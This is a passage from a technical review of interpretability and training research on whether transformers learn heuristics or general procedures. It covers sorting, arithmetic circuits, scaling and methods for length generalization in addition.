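A list of 16 numbers contains on average about one pair that differs by 1, so close pairs are common in training but long runs of close numbers are rare. Single-stage models failed on lists of 16 consecutive numbers, such as 101 to 116 in mixed order, even though they had seemed perfect at that length. Two-stage models sorted these lists. More crowded training data reduced the weakness. When trained on lists of 64 numbers, single-stage models sorted 64 consecutive numbers without error.

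These models are hard to classify as using either heuristics or algorithms. The single-stage method depends on numbers being spread out, as a heuristic might, but the two-stage method also treats small and large gaps differently. The number of stages doesn't settle the classification either, because when Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads, all the models could sort longer lists, including those that did not need the second layer.

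### Steering the outcome with initial weights

Gatmiry and colleagues changed the spread of the random initial weights in one layer at a time, and trained 100 models for each setting.

| Spread in layer 1 | Spread in layer 2 | Two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |

The proposed explanation is that larger initial weights make a layer learn faster at first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second has developed a role, the remaining error does little to change the second layer. The outcome would then depend on which layer learns faster early in training, even though both solutions eventually reach almost zero loss.

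Whether a model was single-stage or two-stage also depended on the range of the numbers and the size of the model's vectors. Almost all models were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, but most were two-stage when they went up to 512. With numbers up to 256, models with 32-dimensional vectors were always two-stage, and those with 80-dimensional vectors never were. The second layer seems to become useful when one layer can't easily distinguish neighbouring numbers.

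Initial weights also matter in tasks that combine several simple operations. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on such tasks in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, and found that the overall scale of the initial weights strongly affected whether the transformers learned the separate operations or memorised what the combinations do.

### Simplicity bias

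*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions. It could favour an algorithm, which replaces many special cases with one procedure, or a heuristic, which leaves most of the task out. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the choice as a trade-off. They suppose that training selects the solution $p$ with the lowest total cost,

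$$C(p) + N\,e(p),$$

where $C(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the solution, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $e(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its predictions.

Suppose a heuristic takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.05 extra bits per example, while an exact procedure takes 600 bits and needs no extra bits. The heuristic has the shorter total description below 10,000 examples, and the procedure has the shorter one above that. The critical dataset size in grokking is a similar threshold, except that the solution rejected above it is memorisation.

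More data doesn't always favour the procedure, however. If the heuristic is right on every training example, no amount of similar data will change which one training favours. The procedure can also make errors, as it does when a graph is too large for the number of layers in the network, and adding more graphs from the same mixture adds to those errors too.

Marty and colleagues point out that, with enough data, a network can also abandon a reliable rule for a more complex one that fits the training data slightly better but fails elsewhere. They tested this with images of handwritten digits, in which colour was a simple but unreliable clue to the answer and small watermarks were a complex one. When the amount of data changed, the networks switched between clues as the theory predicted. Simplicity bias can therefore help a network keep a general rule, as well as prevent it from learning one.

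This theory describes an ideal learner that always finds the simplest solution, so it cannot explain why sorting models with the same architecture and training data learned different solutions. It is also unclear which of these solutions is simpler. The single-stage method uses fewer layers, but Gatmiry and colleagues suspect that it needs larger weights when the model's vectors are short.

Their results on other tasks also count against the idea that simpler solutions generalise better. They trained the same kind of transformer to find the smallest of 16 numbers, this time allowing repeated values. Again, some models needed the second attention layer and some didn't, but now the single-stage models did better on longer lists.

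The difference comes from the inputs on which each solution fails. Two-stage models had trouble when many values were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. Single-stage models coped better with such lists but worse with repeated values. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of a score, so if the minimum has score $a_1$ and $n$ copies of the next value each have score $a_2$, the minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

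$$a_1 - a_2 > \ln n.$$

For 100 copies, the difference has to exceed 4.6. A second layer may help produce such a difference, but this would improve results on longer lists only if repeated values are the main difficulty there. In a third task, paying an amount with the largest available coins, models that relied more on the second layer tended to do better on longer inputs, though this pattern was less consistent than in sorting.

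Theory offers no general rule to weigh against these cases. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory links generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, and that no proof links it to the simplicity of an individual model. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that networks generalised better on some datasets when their activation functions, which convert a neuron's input into its output, were changed so that the networks could learn more complex solutions.

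### Stable heuristics and divided runs

Repeated training runs can show whether a heuristic is a reliable result of training or partly due to chance. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using 50 sets of initial weights for each mixture of data. To turn "The dog that can bark will run" into a question, a model has to move the main auxiliary verb, "will", to the front. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "can", and produces nonsense. Both rules gave the same answer on the training questions.

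Whether the models learned the correct rule depended on another task in the same training data, in which they only had to repeat statements. When none of these statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, such as "that can bark", all 50 models failed to learn the rule. When every statement had one, most models learned it. Such clauses make neighbouring words a poor guide to what comes next, so tracking the structure of the sentence helps a model even when it only has to repeat it.

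Mixed data produced less predictable results. Every model scored 100% on ordinary test questions, but on questions that separated the rules, some switched back and forth during training. The runs that settled scored either 100% or 0% on those questions. When 10% of the repeated statements lacked the helpful kind of clause, different initial weights led to opposite results. When the training data had few different sentence structures, models tended to memorise sentences instead of learning either rule.

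Heuristics are therefore a stable end point of training in at least two situations. One is when the training data never contradict them, as in the grammar runs without the helpful clauses. The other is when the network can't apply the full procedure to many of the examples, as with graphs beyond its capacity, so the heuristics keep reducing the loss. In either case, retraining from new initial weights is unlikely to help unless the data or the network also changes. When the data support two solutions and neither has a clear advantage, the outcome varies from run to run. In sorting, for example, changing one layer's initial weights by 20% to 30% was enough to determine which solution the network learned.

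Llama 3 8B may have learned a bag of heuristics because approximate rules get most sums in its training text right. Alternatively, a different set of initial weights might have led to a cleaner procedure. Nikankin and colleagues examined only one training run of each model, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

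## Do longer training and larger models replace heuristics with procedures?

A model that relies on heuristics halfway through training could still learn a procedure by the end, and a large model could learn a procedure that a small one never does. Researchers study the first possibility by comparing *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during one training run. They study the second by comparing finished models of different sizes, preferably from one family with similar training data.

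### Arithmetic over one training run

Nikankin and colleagues could follow Pythia-6.9B through its 143,000 training steps because its developers released checkpoints. The researchers examined the model every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which it did well enough at arithmetic.

They took the neurons that fitted a rule in the final model and checked whether they already fitted the same rule at earlier checkpoints. The share that matched grew gradually over training, so the model built up its final heuristics over time. Earlier checkpoints also had heuristic neurons that later lost their role, but these mattered less. On average, the neurons that kept their role accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution at each checkpoint.

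The researchers then repeated their knockout experiment at every checkpoint to look for another mechanism. Switching off the neurons whose rules matched a prompt always lowered accuracy much more than switching off random heuristic neurons. If another mechanism had produced the answers at early checkpoints, removing the heuristics there should have lowered accuracy only a little. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism or that a later one was replacing them.

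This is weak evidence about what longer training could do, because Pythia never became good at arithmetic. Even the final model gets most additions and nearly all subtractions wrong. It gets 75% of divisions right, but half of the division problems have the answer 0. The study also skips the first 16% of training, so it could have missed a mechanism that appeared and disappeared early. The knockouts can't show whether the neurons are separate rules or parts of a procedure. Pythia-6.9B is one of the models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged on a helix.

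The number representations that such a procedure would use also seem to develop gradually. *Convergent Evolution* reports that Fourier features with periods of 2, 5 and 10 grow smoothly from the start of training on text, without the sudden change seen in grokking. It attributes this to the fact that a language model is continually trained on new text, so it has no fixed set of examples to memorise first.

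Sudden improvement can also happen without memorisation. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models that saw each example only once performed poorly for a long time while they built up useful internal features, then abruptly mastered the whole task. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while a model's mechanism changes.

### From familiar names to right answers

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found clearer changes in the strategies models use to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is the right answer, but France appears about three times as often in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. Choosing the name that appears more often still works fairly well overall, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more.

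The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters for two passes over about a billion tokens. Most of this was ordinary text, mixed with varying amounts of task data (sentences stating which of two countries is larger). At each checkpoint, they used a logistic regression to predict the model's choices from how often each name had appeared so far in training, which name came first in the prompt, and the ratio of the countries' real areas. They measured the importance of each factor by how much worse the predictions became without it. For example, if the regression predicts 90% of choices correctly with all three factors and 72% without the area ratio, the area ratio has an importance of 18 percentage points.

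The amount of task data determined which strategies appeared during the run of about 7,500 steps.

| Task data | Favours familiar names | Favours a position in the prompt | Favours the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Peaks at step 200, fades by 1,000 | Until the end | Never |
| 0.01% | Same | Until the end | Never |
| 0.1% | Same | For a shorter time | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Same | No such phase | Within the first 1,000 steps |

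Not every model therefore has to go through a stage of preferring the first or last name. This preference persists when the data contain too few comparisons to make learning the areas worthwhile.

The preference for familiar names comes from the text. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, this phase became much weaker. The models reached the right answers earliest when the task data were balanced in the same way. Selecting the text also changed its topics, which may have contributed to the effect. With ordinary text, the preference shrank but never vanished. Late in training, the models were still more accurate when the larger country was also the more familiar one.

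Chan and colleagues call the last strategy the "correct algorithm", but they inferred it from a regression on the model's outputs and did not trace a circuit. The regression shows that the model's choices follow the countries' real areas. A model could make such choices by retrieving two areas and comparing them, or by adding up many rules that each favour some group of large countries.

The models could also have memorised the comparisons, because the main experiments tested them on pairs that could appear in the task data. To check this, the researchers trained another model with 1% task data but left out 4,644 of the 23,220 pairs. The areas became about as important on the omitted pairs as on the others, so a table of memorised pairs cannot explain the result. But each country could still appear in about 170 other pairs, so the model could have learned a score for how often each country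 is the larger one and compared those scores without storing any areas. Leaving whole countries out of the task data would test this.

### Procedures that keep the old heuristics

Interventions give better evidence of what happens to a heuristic when a model develops a procedure. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer to read 17-line programs and give the value of one variable. If a program contains k = 2, j = k and w = j, then w is 2. The model had to follow chains of up to four assignments and ignore irrelevant ones.

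At first, the model learned only to answer with a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% as it began to pick the number in the first line, or sometimes the second. This heuristic often works because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. Much later, accuracy rose again and eventually passed 99.9%.

The researchers tested how the number reaches the answer by replacing some of the model's activity with its activity on a copy of the program that had a different starting number. When the answer is not in the first line, the number generally moves along the chain from one assignment to the next, mainly in layers 6 to 9. One attention head handles both the second and third links, as expected if the model reuses the same operation. The evidence is weaker for chains of four assignments, where the researchers could not trace the number past the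 second link.

But when the answer is in the first line, the finished model still mostly uses its old shortcut and sends that number straight to the end, although the shortcut for the second line disappeared. Wu and colleagues conclude that the procedure developed on top of the heuristics and overrides them only when they would fail. A nearly perfect score can therefore come from a mixture of heuristics and a procedure.

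A procedure can also replace another solution without changing accuracy. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers to continue patterns of arbitrary symbols. For example, the next word after "cup pen pen, hat key" should be "key", because the last two items in the first group match. After "cup pen cup, hat key", it should be "hat".

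The researchers tested for an abstract rule by replacing the model's usual activity for one pattern with its usual activity for the other. If the model represents the rule separately from the symbols, its answer should switch from "key" to "hat". In a model trained with 50 symbols, these swaps never worked when accuracy first reached 95%, but they began to work after about 6.5 times as much training. With 500 or more symbols, the rule appeared at the same time as accurate answers. With 100 symbols, swaps worked 5% of the time when the data contained two patterns and 95% of the time when it contained ten. More varied data made it harder for the model to succeed by using statistics about particular symbols.

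### Why size could work in either direction

The compression account of simplicity bias gives one reason to expect procedures to replace heuristics eventually, since more data can make a longer but more accurate solution worthwhile. A single procedure can also replace many rules, and several tasks can share its parts, as calculations with months, hours and plain numbers do in Llama 3.1 8B.

However, a larger network has room for more separate rules, so size could reduce the pressure to compress them. Li and Webb compared their usual 86-million-parameter model with one of about half a million parameters. When the small model first reached 95% accuracy on the task with 50 symbols, 96% of the swaps already worked, compared with none in the large one. They suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution and had to learn the rule from the start. The small model needed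 more steps than the large one to solve the task.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory in which growth mainly adds separate skills. They wanted to explain why the average loss of language models falls so regularly as the models grow. They assume that knowledge consists of discrete units, called *quanta*, which a network has either learned or not, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. The $k$th quantum helps with a fraction of examples

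$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly usefulness declines. After a network has learned the first $n$ quanta, the avoidable part of its loss comes from all the others:

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \text{constant} \times n^{-\alpha}.$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta, $n$, grows in proportion to the size of the network. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083. Halving the avoidable loss would then take about 4,200 times as many parameters and quanta. The theory includes no process that merges old quanta into a more general one.

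The theory works well on an artificial task with 500 subtasks of very different frequencies. Networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, while their average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues grouped a small Pythia model's predictions by the weights they seemed to depend on, and the sizes of the groups declined roughly as predicted, with an exponent of −1.24 instead of −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Most individual predictions also improved over several model sizes, not at just one. This could mean that each prediction depends on many quanta, or that learning is not discrete at all. They say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and acknowledge that scaling might completely change what networks learn.

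Even if the theory is right, it doesn't predict a bag of heuristics, because a quantum can be a fact, a narrow rule or a whole algorithm. Suppose a general procedure for addition helps with every sum, while a rule for adding numbers that end in 6 and 8 helps with 2% of them. In one version of the theory, learning time is inversely proportional to frequency of use, so the network would learn the procedure in a fiftieth of the time. The procedure is probably much harder to learn than the rule, but the theory treats all quanta as equally hard.

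It also treats them as independent, although Michaud and colleagues suggest that some may depend on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes later work on such dependencies, including evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If learning builds up in this way, early heuristics could become parts of a later procedure.

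### The same task at different sizes

For arithmetic, the most direct comparison is between Llama 3 8B and 70B. Nikankin and colleagues found similar circuits in both. The 70B model gets 99% of multiplications and 73% of divisions right, while the 8B model gets 84% and 92%. Switching off matching neurons had a stronger effect in the 70B model than in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J. The researchers suspect that its size and newer training methods gave it a more developed bag of heuristics than the two older models. They ran the same tests on both Llama models, so they could have missed a shared procedure in either. Feucht and colleagues, who found such a procedure for addition, examined only an 8B model.

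Size made a larger difference in the four OLMo-2 models that Chan and colleagues analysed with their regression. These models were trained on ordinary data, without the added comparisons. All four first favoured familiar names and then a position in the prompt. Only the two largest went on to favour the right answer.

| Model | Right answers become dominant | Final accuracy on country areas |
|---|---|---|
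| 1B | Never | 61% |
| 7B | Never | 65% |
| 13B | After about 1 trillion tokens | 74% |
| 32B | After about 400 billion tokens | 85% |

Longer training did not help the 1B model overall. It was right 67% of the time after 5 billion tokens, 44% after 693 billion, and 61% after 4 trillion. Even the 32B model did not reach the last phase on every one of the nine kinds of comparison tested, which included the box office takings of films and the ages of universities.

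These results may differ from those of the symbol-pattern experiment, in which the smaller model learned the rule directly, because the tasks require different amounts of stored knowledge. The pattern rule needs almost none, whereas comparing countries requires facts about each of them. This strategy doesn't require a large model, since the models with 163 million parameters learned to compare countries from about a million tokens of task data, seen twice, while OLMo-2 7B failed to do so from nearly 4 trillion tokens of general training data. Size seems to help a model learn the facts, or the comparison, from text that rarely states them directly. In graph tasks, too, the outcome depends on how well a model's capacity matches its data.

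A model can know the relevant facts and still rely on surface cues, though. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models for numbers, such as the lengths of two rivers, and for comparisons between them. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, surface cues predicted the comparisons better than the models' own numbers did. Models with 32 billion parameters used their numbers more when those numbers were more reliable, so they could outperform smaller models even where the smaller models had more accurate numbers.

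*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar order in OLMo-2 for tasks in which the prompt supplies labelled examples. At the first checkpoint tested, both the 1B and 7B models could already copy a repeated label. The ability to find a label by its item's class came last, and only the 7B model developed it, by 630 billion training tokens.

### More parts, same procedure

On some simple language tasks, small and large models use the same procedure. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia models continue the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to turn attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name, Mary.

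These steps appeared in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences. Once formed, the steps remained stable through training even when the attention heads that carried them out changed. In the smallest model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, while other heads took over. Larger models generally used more components for the same task.

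This affects how to interpret the 79% figure for Pythia's arithmetic. Neurons may also swap roles during training, so tracking individual neurons can make a mechanism look less stable than it is.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) also found one mechanism at every size tested in Pythia and Gemma 3. The mechanism links a word such as "what" to its role later in the sentence, as in "What did Mary buy?", and is used for several kinds of construction. Models with more layers finish this linking in earlier layers. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks, which small models can't solve, may allow more varied algorithms and show different trends.

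Differences in architecture can also look like effects of size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared six models from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. In those with grouped-query attention, where several heads share part of their computation, one or two heads dominated each circuit on both easy and hard inputs. In models with standard attention, circuits spread over tens to hundreds of heads, and the leading heads changed with difficulty. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention and Pythia uses standard attention, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

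### What remains unknown about frontier models

The largest model in these comparisons has 70 billion parameters, and the largest one that researchers followed through training has 32 billion. Researchers need a model's intermediate versions to study how it changes during training, and they also need its training text to count how often a name appears there. Developers of the most capable models generally release neither.

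The trends in smaller models are too inconsistent to extrapolate. The arithmetic mechanism looked much the same from 8 to 70 billion parameters, but the strategy for comparing countries changed between 7 and 13 billion. The checkpoint studies also cover only pretraining, so they cannot show whether later training, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, strengthens existing heuristics or replaces them.

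Researchers outside the companies that build frontier models mostly have to rely on the models' outputs. Bie and colleagues found that accuracy on long sums did not always fall steadily with length, and that errors from misaligned digits often recurred at regular intervals as the sums got longer, perhaps because of how the models split numbers into tokens. Such patterns can show where a method fails. But if a newer model made no errors on these sums, its outputs alone would not show whether it had learned a complete procedure or a larger set of heuristics.

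## Why do transformers fail on longer inputs, and what helps?

A network that has learned column addition from numbers of up to 20 digits should also be able to add 100-digit numbers. Researchers often check for a general procedure by testing *length generalization*, or correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training, because the test requires only the model's answers.

However, a model that fails on longer inputs may still be running a correct procedure. The two-layer transformers of Ye and colleagues, for instance, could follow paths of up to 9 links by a general method, but had too few layers to follow a tenth link. Small errors also add up over a long answer, as they do with close carries.

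Success is ambiguous too, because long carries are rare in random sums. Two random digits sum to 9 in 10% of cases, so three columns in a row do so only once in a thousand. A heuristic that works out each carry from the three columns to its right, and guesses when all three sum to 9, would get about 95% of random 100-digit sums right. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) therefore also uses "hard carry" sums such as 381 + 619 = 1000, in which the carry runs through the whole number.

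### What can block a correct procedure

With *absolute position encoding*, a transformer learns a separate vector for each position in the input. With one token per character, a sum of two 20-digit numbers takes up at most 63 positions, including the answer. In a sum of two 100-digit numbers, the last digit of the second number is at position 201. If no training example was that long, the vector for that position still has its random initial values and contains no information about which column the digit belongs to.

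*Relative* encodings use the distance between two tokens instead. The most common one, rotary encoding, rotates each token's vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position before attention compares them. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports that with rotary encoding, a rule for selecting tokens by position transfers exactly to longer inputs, whereas absolute encoding limits the rule to the training range.

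Addition is harder because the distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers. In 653 + 49, each digit of the second number comes three tokens after the digit it is added to. In a sum of two 100-digit numbers, matching digits are 101 tokens apart, and a model trained on 20-digit numbers has never had to match digits more than 21 tokens apart. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that another encoding, ALiBi, lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, which weakens the links that a long carry needs. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes that rotary encoding may also harm length generalization in practice.

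Positions unseen in training explain only part of the failure on longer inputs. In experiments on automata, Liu and colleagues randomly shifted the training inputs so that training covered every position used in testing. This improved results on longer inputs but did not make them perfect, and neither did removing the position encoding.

Attention also spreads over more tokens as inputs grow, as it does in the task of finding the smallest number in a list. If the right token's score is 5 higher than every other token's, it gets 75% of the attention among 50 tokens but only 23% among 500. The attention output is then mostly a mixture of the other tokens.

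Finally, a transformer has a fixed number of layers. If a procedure needs one more step for each extra digit and has no parallel version that the network can use, long inputs can require more steps than those layers can perform.

Larger models do not remove these obstacles. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit sums all failed on 20-digit ones.

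### Lining up the digits

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, divide addition into finding the right digits and adding them with the carry. They expected finding the digits to be harder, because adding them with the carry has only 200 possible cases. When models trained on sums of up to 10 digits failed on 11-digit ones, the models had often used a digit next to the correct one.

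For example, suppose a model adds 653 and 049. It correctly adds 3 and 9 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1. If it then adds 5 and 9 instead of 5 and 4, it gets 15 with the carry, writes 5 and carries 1. Its answer is 752 instead of 702, although it did every addition and carry correctly. Checking only the final answer would not distinguish this error from one caused by a missing rule.

Two changes to the way sums are written make the task easier. The first is to reverse the answer, so that 702 becomes 207 and the model writes the units first. The model can then work out each carry from the previous column. In the example, the lookahead heuristic fails because the tens digits 5 and 4 sum to 9, the only sum that doesn't determine the carry. With the answer reversed, the model has already written 0 for the tens when it reaches the hundreds, so a carry must have come into the tens column and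 another must go out.

The second change adds *index hints*, letters that label the columns. The sum becomes "a6b5c3 + a0b4c9 = c2b0a7". To produce the digit after b in the answer, the model finds the earlier copies of b and reads the digits after them, 5 and 4. Transformers learn this kind of lookup easily.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found that without hints, models did no better than chance on sums at least five digits longer than those in training. With hints and reversed answers, most runs solved 50-digit hard-carry sums perfectly once training included sums of more than 40 digits. With hints but answers in the usual order, models generalized to longer random sums but failed completely on hard-carry sums. They could learn this format too when the training data contained long carries as often as short ones.

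Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined reversed digits and hints with two further methods. *Randomized positions* give the tokens increasing but irregular position numbers, such as 3, 17, 40 and 88, drawn from a range larger than any test input needs. The model therefore meets large position numbers even in short sums. The other method, an encoding called FIRE, adds to each attention score the value

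$$f\!\left(\frac{\psi(i-j)}{\psi(\max\{L,\,i\})}\right), \qquad \psi(x) = \log(cx+1),$$

where $i$ is the current position, $j$ is the earlier position that it attends to, $f$ is a small learned network, and $c$ and $L$ are learned numbers. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so even a very long input gives $f$ values in a familiar range.

In one study, the best transformer trained on sums of up to 40 digits got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Models trained on shorter sums generalized much less. Those trained on up to 10 digits failed on anything longer, those trained on up to 20 reached 25 digits, and those trained on up to 30 reached 45.

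### Numbering the columns

Index hints double the length of the answer, because the model has to produce a hint with each digit. Two groups avoided this by putting the column labels into the position encoding. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) introduced *Abacus embeddings*, which represent each digit's place within its own number. When numbers are written with their digits reversed, all units digits share one vector, all tens digits share another, and so on.

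During training, the count starts from a random number between 1 and 100, so the model also learns vectors that 20-digit sums would otherwise never use. Models trained on sums of up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums, averaged over three runs.

*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha et al., 2024) introduced a very similar method at about the same time. It keeps the operands in their usual order, pads the shorter one with zeros, reverses the answer, and gives digits with the same place value the same position number. In 653 + 049, the hundreds might get position number 6, the tens 7 and the units 8. The digits 2, 0 and 7 of the reversed answer then get 8, 7 and 6. One-layer models trained on up to 30 digits had a median accuracy above 95% on sums of up to 200 digits. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit sums, and training on up to 160 extended the range to 500.

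Cho and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer with two attention heads can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of the model's vectors. No one-layer transformer can fully solve the task without position information. The attention patterns of a trained model closely resembled those in the proof, which is better evidence than accuracy alone that the model learned a procedure. Six-layer models did slightly worse than shallower ones on long sums. Cho and colleagues suspect that the extra layers let the models learn shortcuts that work only at the training lengths.

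Each of these methods has a built-in limit on input length. Zhou, Alon and colleagues used 102 hint symbols, and the Abacus models learned vectors for only about 120 places. Cho and colleagues set the maximum for position coupling at 200 digits in their main tests. Beyond the limit, the labels have no learned meaning, even if the addition rule is general.

### Repeating a step

A *looped transformer* addresses the problem of fixed depth by applying the same block of layers as many times as the input requires. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) trained such models on binary numbers, without position encodings or reversed digits.

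A loop can add two binary numbers by keeping two rows of bits. Each pass adds the rows without carrying to get the new first row, then writes the carries in the second row, one column to the left. For 11 + 01 (3 + 1 in decimal), the rows become 10 and 10, then 000 and 100, and finally 100 and 000, which gives the answer, 100. Fan and colleagues wrote a similar program by hand to show that such a loop exists, but they did not train the models on its intermediate results.

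Instead, they set the number of passes for each training example and corrected only the model's final answer. A 7-digit example trains the block to finish after 7 passes, and an 8-digit one after 8, so the block has to learn a step that works when repeated. After training on up to about 20 digits, the models computed the parity of more than 40 bits almost perfectly. They were also nearly perfect at addition and at copying a string of bits at ten digits beyond the training length, where ordinary transformers failed.

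In these tests, the researchers also supplied the number of passes. The model could instead stop when it was most confident of its answer, which worked well for addition but less reliably for tasks where the output kept changing after the right answer appeared. McLeish and colleagues combined loops with column numbers. Adding the loops and feeding the original input back into later layers raised average accuracy from 92.9% to 99.1% on sums beyond the training range, with up to 100 digits.

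A *scratchpad* also provides repetition, because the model writes intermediate results and reads them back. For parity, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had the model list the label of each 1 and write whether the count so far was odd or even, so each new token needed only one update. When training included strings longer than 35 bits, most runs reached perfect accuracy on 50 bits, whereas models without a scratchpad did not generalize to longer strings at all. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* combines scratchpads with position coupling, which lets models multiply, and add many numbers, at about two to three times the training length.

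Writing out intermediate steps can lower accuracy if those steps are harder for a transformer than the original task. This happened when the task was to find the most common symbol in a sequence and the model used a scratchpad that looked natural to people.

### Training on the model's own answers

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, did not change the transformer architecture and used no position encoding. They first trained a model on correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written in reverse order. They then had the model answer 50,000 sums of 17-digit numbers and trained it further on a mixture of data that included those answers. They repeated this, adding one digit each round, and accuracy stayed close to perfect up to 100 digits.

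The method works only if the model is usually right on problems one step beyond its training. Otherwise, wrong answers enter the training data and cause more errors in the next round. Training on sums in the usual digit order failed in this way until the researchers discarded answers that were much shorter than the others. The model then progressed from 10-digit to 70-digit sums with more than 98% accuracy.

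For multiplication, they trained five models to write out intermediate steps and kept only answers on which at least four agreed. When multiplying 5-digit by 6-digit numbers, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the kept answers were right. With this agreement check and the length filter, the models progressed from 5-digit to 9-digit factors with nearly perfect accuracy. Without any filtering, accuracy on two 6-digit factors was only 13.7% after seven rounds.

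By the end, these models have trained on long sums, so they no longer pass the original test. They extend by only one digit at a time, a much smaller step than going from 16 digits to 100. The result for the usual digit order is also compatible with a heuristic, because a rule that looked four columns ahead would solve more than 99% of random 70-digit sums.

The table compares the main addition results. All the sums are decimal except those for looped transformers.

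| Method | Correct examples up to | Tested at | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints, FIRE and randomized positions | 40 digits | 100 digits | Over 98% (best of 10 runs) |
| Abacus embeddings | 20 | 100 | Up to 99% (mean of 3 runs) |
| Position coupling | 30 | 200 | Over 95% (median of 8 runs) |
| Looped transformers | About 20 | About 30 | Almost all |
| Own answers, reversed digits | 16 | 100 | Almost all |
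| Own answers, usual order | 10 | 70 | Over 98% |

Within months, column numbering beat the record set with hints and FIRE. Lee and colleagues' method did not extend addition as far as position coupling had, but it needs no special position numbers.

### Lucky and unlucky runs

The best of ten runs can do much better than a typical one. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten FIRE models on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. All ten were perfect at the training lengths. On longer sums, some stayed nearly perfect up to 100 digits, while others fell to 0% accuracy by 90 digits. Changing the order of the training data also changed the outcome, although some sets of initial weights did well in every order.

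Performance at the training lengths therefore doesn't show which run has learned a rule that extends to longer inputs. The same was true of the sorting models of Gatmiry and colleagues, where only the two-stage solution extended to much longer lists. The size of the FIRE models made little difference. One with 5 million parameters got 80% of 100-digit sums right, more than one with 268 million. Stronger weight decay helped only slightly.

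Many of these runs seem to have learned most of the procedure. Excluding two runs that failed almost completely, more than 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had just one wrong digit. Errors were about equally common with and without a carry, so a missing carry rule was not the main cause.

Comparisons between methods have to account for this variation. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) trains on sizes from 8 to 32, tests up to 256, and scores each type of model by the best of its five runs. This score shows what training can find, but it may be higher than the median, which reflects a typical run.

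### Tasks that extend without help

On some tasks, transformers can handle longer inputs without any of these aids. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained transformers to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers, and the models then counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. To explain why this works on some tasks but not others, the researchers used RASP, a programming language whose basic operations match those of a transformer. Their restricted version, RASP-L, has no loops and allows almost no arithmetic on positions. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it cannot calculate the middle of the input.

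Their *RASP-L conjecture* is that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

- One transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes the solution.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

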